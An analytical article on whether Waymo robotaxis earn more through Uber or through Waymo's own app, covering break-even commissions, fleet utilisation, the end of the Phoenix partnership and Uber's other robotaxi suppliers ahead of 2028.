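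Uber's commission on a Waymo ride isn't public. As a rough yardstick, Uber's revenue was about 25 percent of its gross bookings in the third quarter of 2026 ($14.8 billion of $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer). At that rate, Waymo would earn as much from 28 trips through Uber as from 21 booked directly. Each car would earn three fares, or $45, more per day through Uber than through Waymo's own app. For the 500 or so cars in Austin and Atlanta, that is about $8 million a year, which is very little for a company valued at $126 billion. The choice matters financially because Waymo may add thousands of cars later.

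The 25 percent could easily be the wrong number, though, because it covers food delivery as well as rides and is affected by accounting rules. Krishnamurthy said on the August call that rides revenue as a share of bookings had fallen by nearly 5 percentage points in a year, and that about 4 of those points came from a change in how Uber's British business is set up.

Uber also looks after Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, so its share of the fare may have to cover that work. For rides in its own app, Waymo would have to pay someone else to charge, clean and park the cars. If that cost $40 a day per car (an invented figure), Waymo could give up 45 percent of the fare to Uber and still do as well as in its own app.

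### How much the break-even moves

The 36 percent figure depends heavily on the gap in trips. The table shows the commission at which a robotaxi would earn the same in either channel, again assuming equal fares and costs.

| Trips per day in Waymo's app | If Uber brings 25 | If Uber brings 28 | If Uber brings 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36% | 43% | 48% |
| 18 | 28% | 36% | 42% |
| 21 | 16% | 25% | 32% |
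| 24 | 4% | 14% | 23% |

Waymo could afford to pay almost half of every fare in the top right corner, and almost nothing in the bottom left. All of these trip counts are plausible.

Fares matter nearly as much. In Austin and Atlanta they match the standard UberX and Comfort prices, as Quartz (2026) notes, so Waymo earns nothing extra from a rider who would have paid more for a robotaxi. In San Francisco, where Waymo sets its own prices, some riders clearly do pay more. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, found in spring 2025 that the average Waymo there cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for an Uber. When Obi repeated the exercise around the end of that year, the averages were $19.69 and $17.47. Waymo's premium had shrunk from 31 to 13 percent. (Passengers often tip human drivers, so the real difference was smaller both times.)

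Waymo would also have to spend money to run its own app and attract customers, and Uber's accounts suggest that this isn't cheap. Uber's adjusted EBITDA was only 5 percent of gross bookings in the third quarter, so most of the 25 percent it recorded as revenue went to costs. Waymo would avoid some of those costs, such as insurance for human drivers, but it would still have to pay for others, such as card fees, refunds, customer support and advertising.

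The next table starts from 28 trips through Uber, 18 through Waymo's app and a $15 fare, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Break-even commission |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Waymo charges 13% more in its own app | 27% |
| Waymo charges 31% more in its own app | 16% |
| Waymo spends $1.50 a trip on marketing, payments and support | 42% |
| Every trip, in either app, costs $2 in electricity, cleaning and wear | 31% |
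| A 13% higher fare, the $1.50 and the $2 together | 29% |

The $2 counts against Uber because a busier car wears out sooner and uses more electricity. The fare premium and the cost of running an app partly offset each other, so the combined figure changes little.

Waymo's fare affects how many trips it sells. If it cut the fare from $15 to $12 and trips rose from 18 to 24 a day, it would take in $288 instead of $270. But after the $2 cost of each trip, it would have only $6 more a day, which hardly justifies driving six more trips in traffic. If it charged a premium instead, it would earn more per trip, but some riders will go back to Uber.

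Winning a customer can pay off over several years, which a single day's income doesn't capture. Suppose Waymo gave someone $30 in discounts to install its app, and that person would otherwise have booked Waymos through Uber at a 25 percent commission. Waymo would save $3.75 on each $15 ride and recover the $30 after eight rides. A commuter would take that many in a week or two, but a tourist might never take them.

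### Are 28 and 18 the right numbers?

Both are companies' figures, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

Khosrowshahi gave his range in response to a question from Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak about what investors should watch over the next year. He didn't say which cities or suppliers he had in mind, and he said "often," so many cars could do worse. The range probably reflects Waymo's cars to a large extent, because Waymo supplies most of the robotaxis on Uber. According to Platform Aeronaut's notes from a 2025 UBS investor conference, Uber's finance chief said the Waymos on Uber were busier than the great majority of human drivers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because many drivers work part-time and even full-time drivers have to stop to sleep.

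Waymo's figure of 18 trips per car per day is a crude average. The "roughly 4,000" cars may include some that are being repaired, being tested or not yet in service. Around the end of June, Quartz, citing TechCrunch, also put the fleet at about 4,000 cars, while the Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal put it at "more than 3,000". If only 3,000 cars made those 500,000 weekly trips, each made about 24 a day, and the break-even commission falls to 15 percent.

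The average also includes the 500 cars on Uber in Austin and Atlanta. If those cars really made 28 trips a day each, the other 3,500 averaged about 16, and the break-even rises to 41 percent.

California is a better check, because Waymo sells all its rides there itself. The state counted about 1.5 million rides in September 2026. Dividing that by the 2,100 or more cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles gives at most about 24 trips per car per day. So in its most established markets, Waymo's app may keep cars nearly as busy as Uber says its own app does. If Waymo's app could do the same in Austin, Uber would have to charge a commission below about 14 percent to compete.

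The California count, about 357,000 rides a week, also makes the other figures hard to reconcile. If Waymo's national total were exactly 500,000, its roughly 1,900 cars in other states would share the remaining 143,000, or about 11 trips per car per day. If the Austin and Atlanta cars made 28 trips a day each, the rest of the cars outside California would average fewer than five. That is probably too few, even for cars in newly opened cities. Most likely the national total is well above 500,000, many of the 4,000 cars aren't in service, the Waymos on Uber make fewer than 28 trips a day, or some combination of these is true.

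Uber may still keep cars busier than Waymo's app in a new city. San Francisco and Los Angeles are very large, dense markets where Waymo has had years to attract customers, so Austin could take a long time to reach 24 trips a day without Uber.

### Why the size of the fleet matters

The swings in demand that favour Uber's hybrid network also affect how many cars Waymo can profitably run. In a hypothetical city, Waymo's own app receives 30 requests an hour for six hours overnight, 150 an hour for twelve ordinary hours, and 375 an hour for six busy ones. Each car can complete 1.5 trips an hour. As before, the rider pays $15 and each trip adds $2 in running costs. Each car also costs $160 a day however many trips it makes, the same invented figure as in the earlier example of Uber owning its cars.

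| | 100 cars | 250 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed per day | 2,880 | 4,230 |
| Requests turned away per day | 1,350 | 0 |
| Trips per car per day | 28.8 | 16.9 |
| Daily income after costs | $21,440 | $14,990 |

The larger fleet serves everyone but earns less. The extra 150 cars are useful only in the busy hours, when they make nine trips each. Those trips bring in $117 per car after running costs, which doesn't cover the $160.

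Waymo could keep the fleet at 100 cars, but then six out of ten people who asked for a ride in the busy hours would be turned away. Many of them would stop opening the app, and the demand that kept the cars full would shrink. On Uber, human drivers would carry those people instead, so they would have no reason to leave, and the 100 robotaxis would still make the same 28.8 trips.

So Uber's hybrid network can help a small fleet even if it brings no extra trips, because it lets the fleet stay small without annoying people. The example also suggests a less flattering explanation for Khosrowshahi's figures, which is that robotaxis on Uber may be very busy mostly because there are so few of them compared with the number of Uber riders. Until customers gave up on it, a small fleet in a popular robotaxi app would be just as busy.

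Waymo wants large fleets, however, and Uber's size is an advantage in keeping them busy. Uber could probably keep all 250 cars as busy as the first 100, because it has many more ride requests. At a 25 percent commission, the 250 cars would then earn $26,600 a day after costs, compared with $14,990 in Waymo's app. With several thousand robotaxis in one city, though, even Uber would run short of riders in the quiet hours.

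Waiting times create a similar problem. An app can offer a quick pickup only if a free car is nearby, so it needs some cars to be idle. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√d), where d is the number of free cars per square mile. Austin has about two Waymos per square mile. The nearest free one is about half a mile away on average if half are free, but about 1.1 miles away if only a tenth are, so the rider will wait more than twice as long.

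In its own app, Waymo has to choose between keeping its cars busy and keeping waits short. Uber can do both because it can send a human driver when the nearest Waymo is too far away. Uber's finance chief made this argument at the UBS conference, according to Platform Aeronaut, saying that consumers need hybrid networks to avoid problems with waiting. This could explain much of the gap between 28 and 18 trips. It also means that Waymo's figure is lower partly because more of its cars are left free, which lets people who want a Waymo get one sooner.

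On Uber, a Waymo car loses a few trips that it was well placed to serve, because riders who are offered a Waymo can switch to a human driver. People who open the Waymo app have already decided that they don't mind a robotaxi.

### What if the same cars were in both apps?

The 36 percent calculation assumes that Waymo uses only one app for all its rides. With multi-homing, Waymo could choose between its own app and Uber's for each ride, which changes the calculation a lot.

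When a car would otherwise sit idle, Waymo gains from any Uber ride that pays it more than the $2 the ride costs to provide. On a $15 fare, that is true up to a commission of about 87 percent. No one would sign a contract at that rate. The limit is much lower when the car already has a direct booking waiting, because taking the Uber ride means giving up what that booking would earn.

In the imaginary city, the 250 cars could make another 2,700 trips in the twelve ordinary hours. If Uber supplied half of those trips at a 25 percent commission, each car would make 22.3 trips a day instead of 16.9, and the fleet's daily income after costs would rise from $14,990 to about $27,500. That is slightly more than the cars would earn on Uber alone, and Waymo would keep its direct customers.

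Waymo gains less from being on Uber if some of its riders there would have booked with it directly. A direct ride leaves Waymo $13 after running costs, while a ride through Uber leaves $9.25, so Waymo still earns more by being on Uber as long as fewer than about 71 percent of those riders would otherwise have booked directly. That is a wide margin in a new market. It would be narrower in San Francisco, where most people who like Waymo probably have its app.

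Multi-homing suits Uber less well. Waymo would want to give its own customers priority in busy hours and offer Uber the leftover cars in quiet ones, such as ten in the morning, when Uber has plenty of human drivers looking for work. Uber would want the cars when demand is high, such as on Saturday night. The companies could partly avoid this conflict by reserving a fixed number of cars for Uber, but Waymo couldn't then use those cars when its own app ran short. They seem to have used this arrangement in Phoenix.

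### What happened in Phoenix

Waymo first sold paid rides in its own app in Phoenix, in 2020, and Phoenix is the only city where riders could also book a Waymo through Uber. In May 2023, Waymo announced a multi-year partnership with Uber that covered rides and local deliveries with "a set number" of vehicles (Waymo, 2023). Rides began that October across Waymo's whole service area, then more than 225 square miles, according to its launch notice (Waymo, 2023). Uber matched riders with the cars much as it now does in Austin.

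Food deliveries followed in April 2024, starting with selected merchants in the suburbs of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa (Waymo, 2024). The deliveries ended in May 2025, and the rides ended in May 2026.

Neither company announced the end of the Phoenix partnership at the time. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reports that riders noticed the cars had disappeared from Uber, and that the companies confirmed it on June 29. Uber told TechCrunch that the contract had reached its end date, as Quartz reported, and the companies didn't renew it. According to Insurance Journal, Uber also said that it had "wound down" the service, which might suggest that Uber chose to leave, but neither company has said whether either of them wanted to renew.

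Commenting on the end of their Phoenix partnership, Waymo called it "a productive pilot" that had led to further expansion and partnerships. Uber called it "an intentionally limited deployment" and said the experience had helped it set up Austin and Atlanta faster. Uber was already preparing to offer another company's robotaxis in Phoenix, and Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026) presented the two developments as related.

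The partnership was also small. Uber's spokesperson said it had reached "just over a dozen vehicles dedicated to the program". Waymo had more than 500 cars in Phoenix by September 2026, so the Uber cars were probably less than 3 percent of its fleet there. The companies haven't published Uber's share of Waymo's Phoenix trips, but unless those cars were extraordinarily busy, it must have been just a few percent by the end. It may have been higher earlier, when Waymo's fleet was smaller.

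The word "dedicated" suggests that the Waymo cars on Uber in Phoenix were separate from the rest of Waymo's fleet there, as does Waymo's statement that it had since integrated them "back into" that fleet. Riders could choose between two apps, but at least by the end, the apps probably weren't drawing on one shared pool of cars. Phoenix is therefore limited evidence about multi-homing, because it never really tested whether Uber could fill the quiet hours of a large Waymo fleet.

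Phoenix allows a rough check on how busy the Uber cars were. Waymo said the partnership had completed "hundreds of thousands" of trips, which should mean at least 200,000. Over about 940 days and 13 cars, that is at least 16 trips per car per day. The true average was probably higher, because the programme only "reached" a dozen cars and must have had fewer earlier. With an average of nine cars, the figure would be about 24. But these estimates could be too high, because the total may include food deliveries and Uber's requests may have gone to a wider set of cars in the first months. The Phoenix figures are consistent with Khosrowshahi's range, but also with Waymo's ordinary average.

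Waymo's behaviour is more revealing. It had almost three years to compare the two apps in Phoenix, with better data than outsiders have, and it never put more than a dozen or so cars on Uber while its own fleet in the city grew into the hundreds. If Uber had been far more profitable per car, Waymo would have had a strong reason to ask to put more cars on it. This is moderate evidence that Waymo's own app was at least good enough in Phoenix. But the companies meant the programme to be small from the start, and Waymo may have preferred to build its own customer base even at some cost.

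After the Uber rides ended, Waymo used the cars for rides from its own app, deliveries for DoorDash, and public transport trips with Via, which runs on-demand transit. Food deliveries and transit trips can fill some of the hours when few people want a taxi, so Waymo doesn't necessarily need a rival's ride-hailing app to keep its cars busy. But neither partnership gives it access to nearly as many customers as Uber has.

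### When each app would earn more

If Uber's commission is near 25 percent and fares are equal, a robotaxi earns more in Waymo's app only if the app brings it more than about 21 trips a day. The app probably can't do that in a city where Waymo has just arrived, because few people have it, each new customer costs money to win, and the fleet may be too small to offer short waits. Uber can fill the cars from the first day, which is presumably why Waymo wanted its help in Austin and Atlanta in 2024. If Uber brought many more trips than Waymo's app could have in those early months, even a high commission would have been justified.

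A Waymo robotaxi should earn more in Waymo's own app in a city like San Francisco, where many people open that app first, some will pay extra, and cars may already make up to 24 trips a day. To compete there, Uber would have to charge Waymo very little or bring riders Waymo can't reach.

In January 2028, Austin and Atlanta will be somewhere in between. People there will have seen Waymos on their streets for more than two years, and visitors from other cities will arrive with Waymo's app installed. But most local customers will have accounts and saved addresses in Uber's app and be used to booking there. If Waymo left Uber entirely on the first day, its utilisation would probably fall, and it might have to discount a lot of rides to recover. Selling in both apps looks much safer financially, provided that Uber agrees to let Waymo's direct customers use the same cars.

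Waymo will soon have better evidence than these estimates. For about four months, from January 2028 until the Uber contract reportedly ends in May, riders in both cities should be able to book Waymo's cars through either app. Waymo will be able to see how many trips each app brings, at what hours, and how many Uber customers switch. Those results should give one company more leverage in any renewal talks, although launch discounts and curious first-time riders could make Waymo's app busier in those months than it will be a year later.

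## Will Uber have enough other robotaxi suppliers by 2028?

Uber's bargaining position in early 2028 will also depend on which other robotaxis it can offer by then. It has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), but signing agreements is easier than replacing Waymo. To do that, a supplier needs hundreds of cars in the right cities that carry passengers without an employee aboard, at a price that Uber or someone else is willing to finance.

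### How many Waymos would Uber have to replace?

Uber expects to have roughly 700 fully autonomous vehicles by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's estimates suggest that more than 500 of them will be Waymos, which would leave fewer than 200 from all other companies combined, including the vehicles in Las Vegas and Abu Dhabi.

Uber's next target, announced in November, is more than 2,000 vehicles. ABC Bourse gives the deadline as "d'ici 2027" ("by 2027"), which could mean the start of that year, but Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) dates it to the end of 2027. The later date must be right, because Uber could hardly triple the fleet in eight weeks.

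If Waymo still has 500 cars on Uber at the end of 2027, the other suppliers will need about 1,500 to meet the target, more than seven times as many as a year earlier. If Waymo has 1,000 by then, the others will need about 1,000. Either would be fast growth. Even with years of practice, Waymo took about ten months to go from 100 to 300 cars in Austin. But several companies can grow at once, and once the software is ready, going from a dozen cars to 100 mostly requires buying cars and opening depots.

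Losing Waymo in May 2028 would then cut Uber's total from about 2,000 robotaxis to 1,500, which sounds manageable. Riders could still get human drivers for most of the lost trips, since the 500 Waymos would make only 14,000 trips a day across two large cities even if each made 28.

Uber can't use robotaxis in London to serve riders in Austin. It would need about 300 more cars in Austin and 200 in Atlanta just to replace the Waymos there today. It would need far more, in several big American cities, before losing its business became much of a threat to Waymo.

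### Where the suppliers stand

The table gives the latest reported stage for each main supplier. The plans for Wayve, Baidu, Pony.ai, Nvidia and Rivian come from Khosrowshahi's remarks on Uber's August call.

| Supplier | Cities on Uber | Stage and next date | Own ride-hailing app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional | Las Vegas | Carrying passengers with no driver since December 2026 | No |
| Zoox | Las Vegas | Carrying passengers with no driver, on Uber since November 2026 | Yes |
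| Avride | Dallas | Carrying passengers since December 2025, at first with a specialist at the wheel | No |
| Nuro, in Lucid cars | San Francisco Bay Area | Testing with no driver; public launch planned for the first quarter of 2027 | No |
| Wayve | London, Tokyo | Has a British permit; both launches planned for late 2026 | No |
| Baidu | London | Launch planned for late 2026 | Yes, in China |
| Pony.ai, with Verne | Zagreb | Launch planned for late 2026 | Yes |
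| Volkswagen | Los Angeles | Launch originally planned for late 2026, with a person aboard | Yes, in Germany |
| Cars using Nvidia's system | Los Angeles, San Francisco | Launches planned for 2027 | No |
| Rivian | San Francisco, Miami | Launches "perhaps" in 2028 | No |

Las Vegas is the best evidence for Uber's strategy so far. Zoox joined Uber's app there on November 16, and *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported on December 2 that Hyundai-owned Motional was now serving Uber customers without drivers. Uber now has two unrelated developers in one American city, neither of them Waymo, and human drivers for the trips the robotaxis don't cover. It wants this kind of market everywhere, though Las Vegas is probably one of the easier places to start because it has wide streets and dry weather.

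Nuro and Lucid may matter more, because they plan to launch in the Bay Area, where Waymo is strongest. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the tests as Uber's return to the robotaxi business. This time Nuro, not Uber, makes the driving system, and Lucid makes the electric SUV.

The driverless tests are in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026). These Silicon Valley suburbs are much easier to drive in than central San Francisco. The companies had spent almost a year testing with safety operators there and in Houston. AiSeek reports that employee rides and fleet production come next, followed by the public launch. A permit to test without a driver doesn't allow a company to sell rides, because California's motor vehicle department and its utilities commission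 issue separate permits. The public service will therefore probably start small even if it starts on time.

Uber also needs Lucid to deliver enough cars to make use of Nuro's software. On the August call, Bank of America's Justin Post asked whether Lucid could deliver the cars it had promised, given recent news about the company. Khosrowshahi replied that Lucid's new chief executive was reworking its costs and focusing on quality, and that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which also owns a large stake in Uber, supported the company. The fund's support makes Lucid less likely to fail, but doesn't ensure that the cars will arrive on time.

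Besides Waymo, Baidu and Pony.ai have some of the longest experience with robotaxis. Baidu reported that its driverless cars were giving more than 250,000 rides a week by the end of October 2025, mostly in China. Waymo had reached that level only a few months earlier. So at least one other company can run robotaxis on a large scale.

But Baidu can't supply Uber in Austin. A US Commerce Department rule finalised in January 2025 bars Chinese automated-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year. The rule also covers Pony.ai and WeRide, which supplies Uber in Abu Dhabi. These companies can reduce Uber's dependence on Waymo worldwide, but not in Texas or Georgia.

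Nvidia and Rivian will probably matter more after 2028 than before it. Nvidia supplies the computers and driving software, but its dates also depend on the partners that have to build them into a car and get it approved. Rivian makes both the car and the software. Khosrowshahi expects its robotaxi to be cheap to build, which would help with financing, but his "perhaps" for 2028 suggests Uber isn't counting on many Rivians when the Waymo contract runs out.

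Uber has also been funding its suppliers. Krishnamurthy said in August that its investments in developers of driving software are tied to milestones and give Uber priority when the technology is ready. He said these partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber had invested. Some of those investors might have invested anyway, but the money makes it less likely that most of Uber's partners will run out of cash before they have a product.

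### Which of them could leave?

Zoox is the supplier most like Waymo. It has its own car, driving system and app, and its parent company has the money to wait. If enough people in Las Vegas install the Zoox app, Zoox will have the same reason as Waymo to take bookings directly and to use Uber mainly for cars that would otherwise be idle.

Baidu and Pony.ai sell rides directly in China, Verne has its own app in Croatia, and Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has run a shared-ride service with its own app in Hamburg since 2019. None of them is nearly as well known to riders in London or Los Angeles as Uber, so they would find it harder to leave Uber there.

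Nuro, Avride, Motional and Wayve are safer partners for Uber because they have no ride-hailing app of their own. Wayve mainly wants to sell its software to carmakers, so it may never want one. But a company that is content to rely on Uber in 2026, with a few dozen cars, could want to sell rides itself once it has 3,000. In 2024, Waymo was content to offer rides in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber, and it now plans to sell them in its own app.

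### Uber's targets and its record

Uber is making better progress in expanding to new cities than in adding cars. In November 2025, it expected to have autonomous vehicles in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026) reported that the goal was at least 15 by April. In August, Uber was in seven cities, and Khosrowshahi said it was on track for 15.

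The launches he named would not be enough to bring Uber to 15 cities. He listed the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, "and potentially more". If all five were additions to the seven, the total would be 12, and the delay in the Bay Area cuts it to 11. Uber would need four more cities from its wider plans, such as Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid and Zurich, which S&P Global listed as intended launches for 2026. In August, Uber was well placed to pass its original target of 10, but it had almost no room for another delay if it was to reach 15.

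The city count is also generous, because Khosrowshahi includes cities where the cars still have a human operator. A city with five cars and an employee in each counts the same as Austin with 300 driverless ones. Operators are a sensible step for a new service, but a robotaxi that carries one saves nothing on labour, and a company can't build a big business that way.

Uber's 28-city target for 2028 counts only the cities where Khosrowshahi said on the August call that he expects to have cars using Nvidia's system. Uber's total could be higher, since it also plans to add cities with its other partners. But the target is harder to meet than a company-wide one, because it depends on one supplier's technology going from no cities on Uber to 28 in about two years.

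S&P Global also reported that Uber intends to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, which is almost certainly a misunderstanding. When Nvidia and Uber announced that ambition in October 2025, they said the growth would start in 2027 and gave no date for reaching 100,000. Uber's current target for the end of 2027 is about 2 percent of that number.

Krishnamurthy gave an even larger number in August, about 120,000 "vehicle commitments" that Uber hopes to deliver over the next few years. If Uber has 2,000 cars at the end of 2027 and wants the other 118,000 by the end of 2031, it will have to add nearly 30,000 a year, about seven times Waymo's whole fleet today. This is possible, since carmakers build far more cars than that, but nothing Uber's suppliers have done so far suggests that the driving systems, depots and permits will be ready so soon. The 2,000 figure is a much better guide to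 what Uber will have when it negotiates with Waymo.

### Who else could serve Austin and Atlanta?

When Uber said in July that it would be prepared to bring other providers to Austin and Atlanta, it didn't name them.

It almost certainly didn't mean Tesla, which already competes with both companies in Austin. Tesla began selling rides there in its own app in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car, and started giving some rides without one in January 2026. Tesla wants people to book in its own app, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long talked about letting Tesla owners add their cars to the same network. So Tesla's robotaxis in Austin give riders an alternative to Uber rather than adding to Uber's supply. They could also push down Waymo's prices, which may make Waymo a little more willing to take extra bookings from Uber.

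Three companies are likely candidates to supply Uber with robotaxis in Austin. Avride has its headquarters there and already works with Uber in Dallas. Volkswagen has tested self-driving vans in Austin since 2023. Zoox has also tested there and has named the city as a future market. All three are familiar with Austin's streets, which gives Uber a better start there than it would have in most cities.

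Atlanta has fewer obvious candidates. May Mobility, a Michigan company, began carrying Lyft passengers in Midtown in September 2025, with a person at the wheel. It also has an agreement to supply Uber in Arlington, Texas, so it could build on both to serve Uber in Atlanta. But it would have to remove its operators and add many more cars before it could replace Waymo.

Nuro and Lucid began testing with operators around the end of 2025 and plan to open to the public in early 2027, about 15 months later. A supplier that needed as long in Austin would have to start testing by October 2026 to be ready for January 2028. Companies usually move faster in their second and third cities, because the software has already learned most of what it needs. Suppliers can probably also test in Austin and Atlanta before exclusivity ends, since the contract seems to cover only what Uber offers to riders.

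Texas and Georgia already allow driverless cars to carry paying passengers, so the law is less of an obstacle there than in Washington or New York. Uber also expects to keep Waymo's current fleet until at least May 2028, so new suppliers don't have to replace it immediately. A reasonable guess is that Austin will have one or two new fleets of a few dozen cars each by mid-2028, but an additional 300 driverless cars would be surprising.

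### Is there a shortcut?

How quickly those fleets grow depends largely on whether newer AI methods let other developers catch up with Waymo. Waymo says they don't. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argued this in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* and in a blog post with ten lessons from Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles.

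Thirumalai mainly criticizes pure end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. He said Waymo tried this, but such systems couldn't by themselves reach its safety standard "at the scale that we operate". Even the largest AI models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently get things wrong. A person can ask a chatbot to try again, but a car that misreads a junction at 40 miles an hour may hit something before it can correct the error.

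He also defended Waymo's expensive equipment. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When Waymo trained its models without one or more of these sensors, the cars' perception was much worse. He argued that better AI can't fully make up for what the sensors miss, and he believes detailed maps are still worth having. Much of this was aimed at Tesla, which relies on cameras alone.

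The words "at the scale that we operate" are important. If a driving system made one dangerous mistake per million miles and each car drove 150 miles a day (both numbers are invented), a company with more cars would see that mistake more often.

| Fleet | Miles per day | Average time between dangerous mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cars | 3,000 | 11 months |
| 200 cars | 30,000 | 33 days |
| 4,000 cars | 600,000 | 40 hours |

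A developer with 20 cars would have a better than even chance of going six months without a dangerous mistake, and could believe that its system was ready. At Waymo's size, the same system would make dangerous mistakes often enough to be in the news every week. Zoox and Motional have shown in Las Vegas that they can carry passengers without a driver, but together they can have at most about 200 cars on Uber there, so the launches don't yet show that they can do it with thousands.

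Waymo benefits if people believe this. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour the company with the longest record, and that fast progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Waymo's long record didn't prevent the school bus failures in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo has also been moving in the same direction as its rivals. It began with many specialised models, such as one for spotting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, and has gradually replaced them with fewer, larger ones. A newcomer can start with the large models and skip years of work that Waymo had to do, though this isn't quite the shortcut Thirumalai was arguing against.

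His argument also applies much more to some of Uber's suppliers than to others. Axios names Wayve, Tesla and Waabi, a Canadian developer that has also agreed to supply Uber, as the companies going furthest with end-to-end systems. But Zoox, founded in 2014, and Nuro, founded in 2016, have taken about a decade to get this far, and both use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Motional is a mixed case, since it paused its service in 2024 and rebuilt its software around larger AI models before returning. So far, the progress on Uber's app in America is mostly evidence that a few other well-funded companies can succeed after many years of development.

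That may be enough for Uber, which doesn't care how its suppliers developed their self-driving systems. If Zoox, Motional and Nuro all succeed, the US will have four serious robotaxi companies including Waymo, and Uber will have an alternative to Waymo in many cities. But four suppliers may be too few to give Uber much bargaining power, as travel websites found with the big airlines. Uber probably needs the shortcut to exist to get the crowded market it describes to investors.

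If it does exist, cars using Nvidia's system should be carrying passengers in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 with nobody at the wheel, and Wayve should be able to remove any operators soon after it launches in London. Many companies would help Uber reach its 2,000 cars. By May 2028, Uber could do without Waymo if the terms were bad, at least outside Austin and Atlanta.

If Waymo is right, many of the launches will still happen on time, but the operators will stay in the cars for longer than planned. Uber will either miss the target of 2,000 or reach it mainly with Waymos. A newcomer whose fleet grows past a few hundred cars may have to pause to fix a rare fault that didn't appear when the fleet was small. Uber would then enter the talks with plenty of partners but still need Waymo's cars.

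The Bay Area delay fits Waymo's view slightly better, while Motional's and Zoox's arrival in Las Vegas fits Uber's. Neither is strong evidence, because a delay of a few months is normal for any new car and the Las Vegas fleets are small. The number of cars each supplier runs without an employee aboard will be much better evidence than the number of cities. Nuro's launch, due by the end of March 2027, should be an early test, because Bay Area riders can easily compare its cars with Waymo's.
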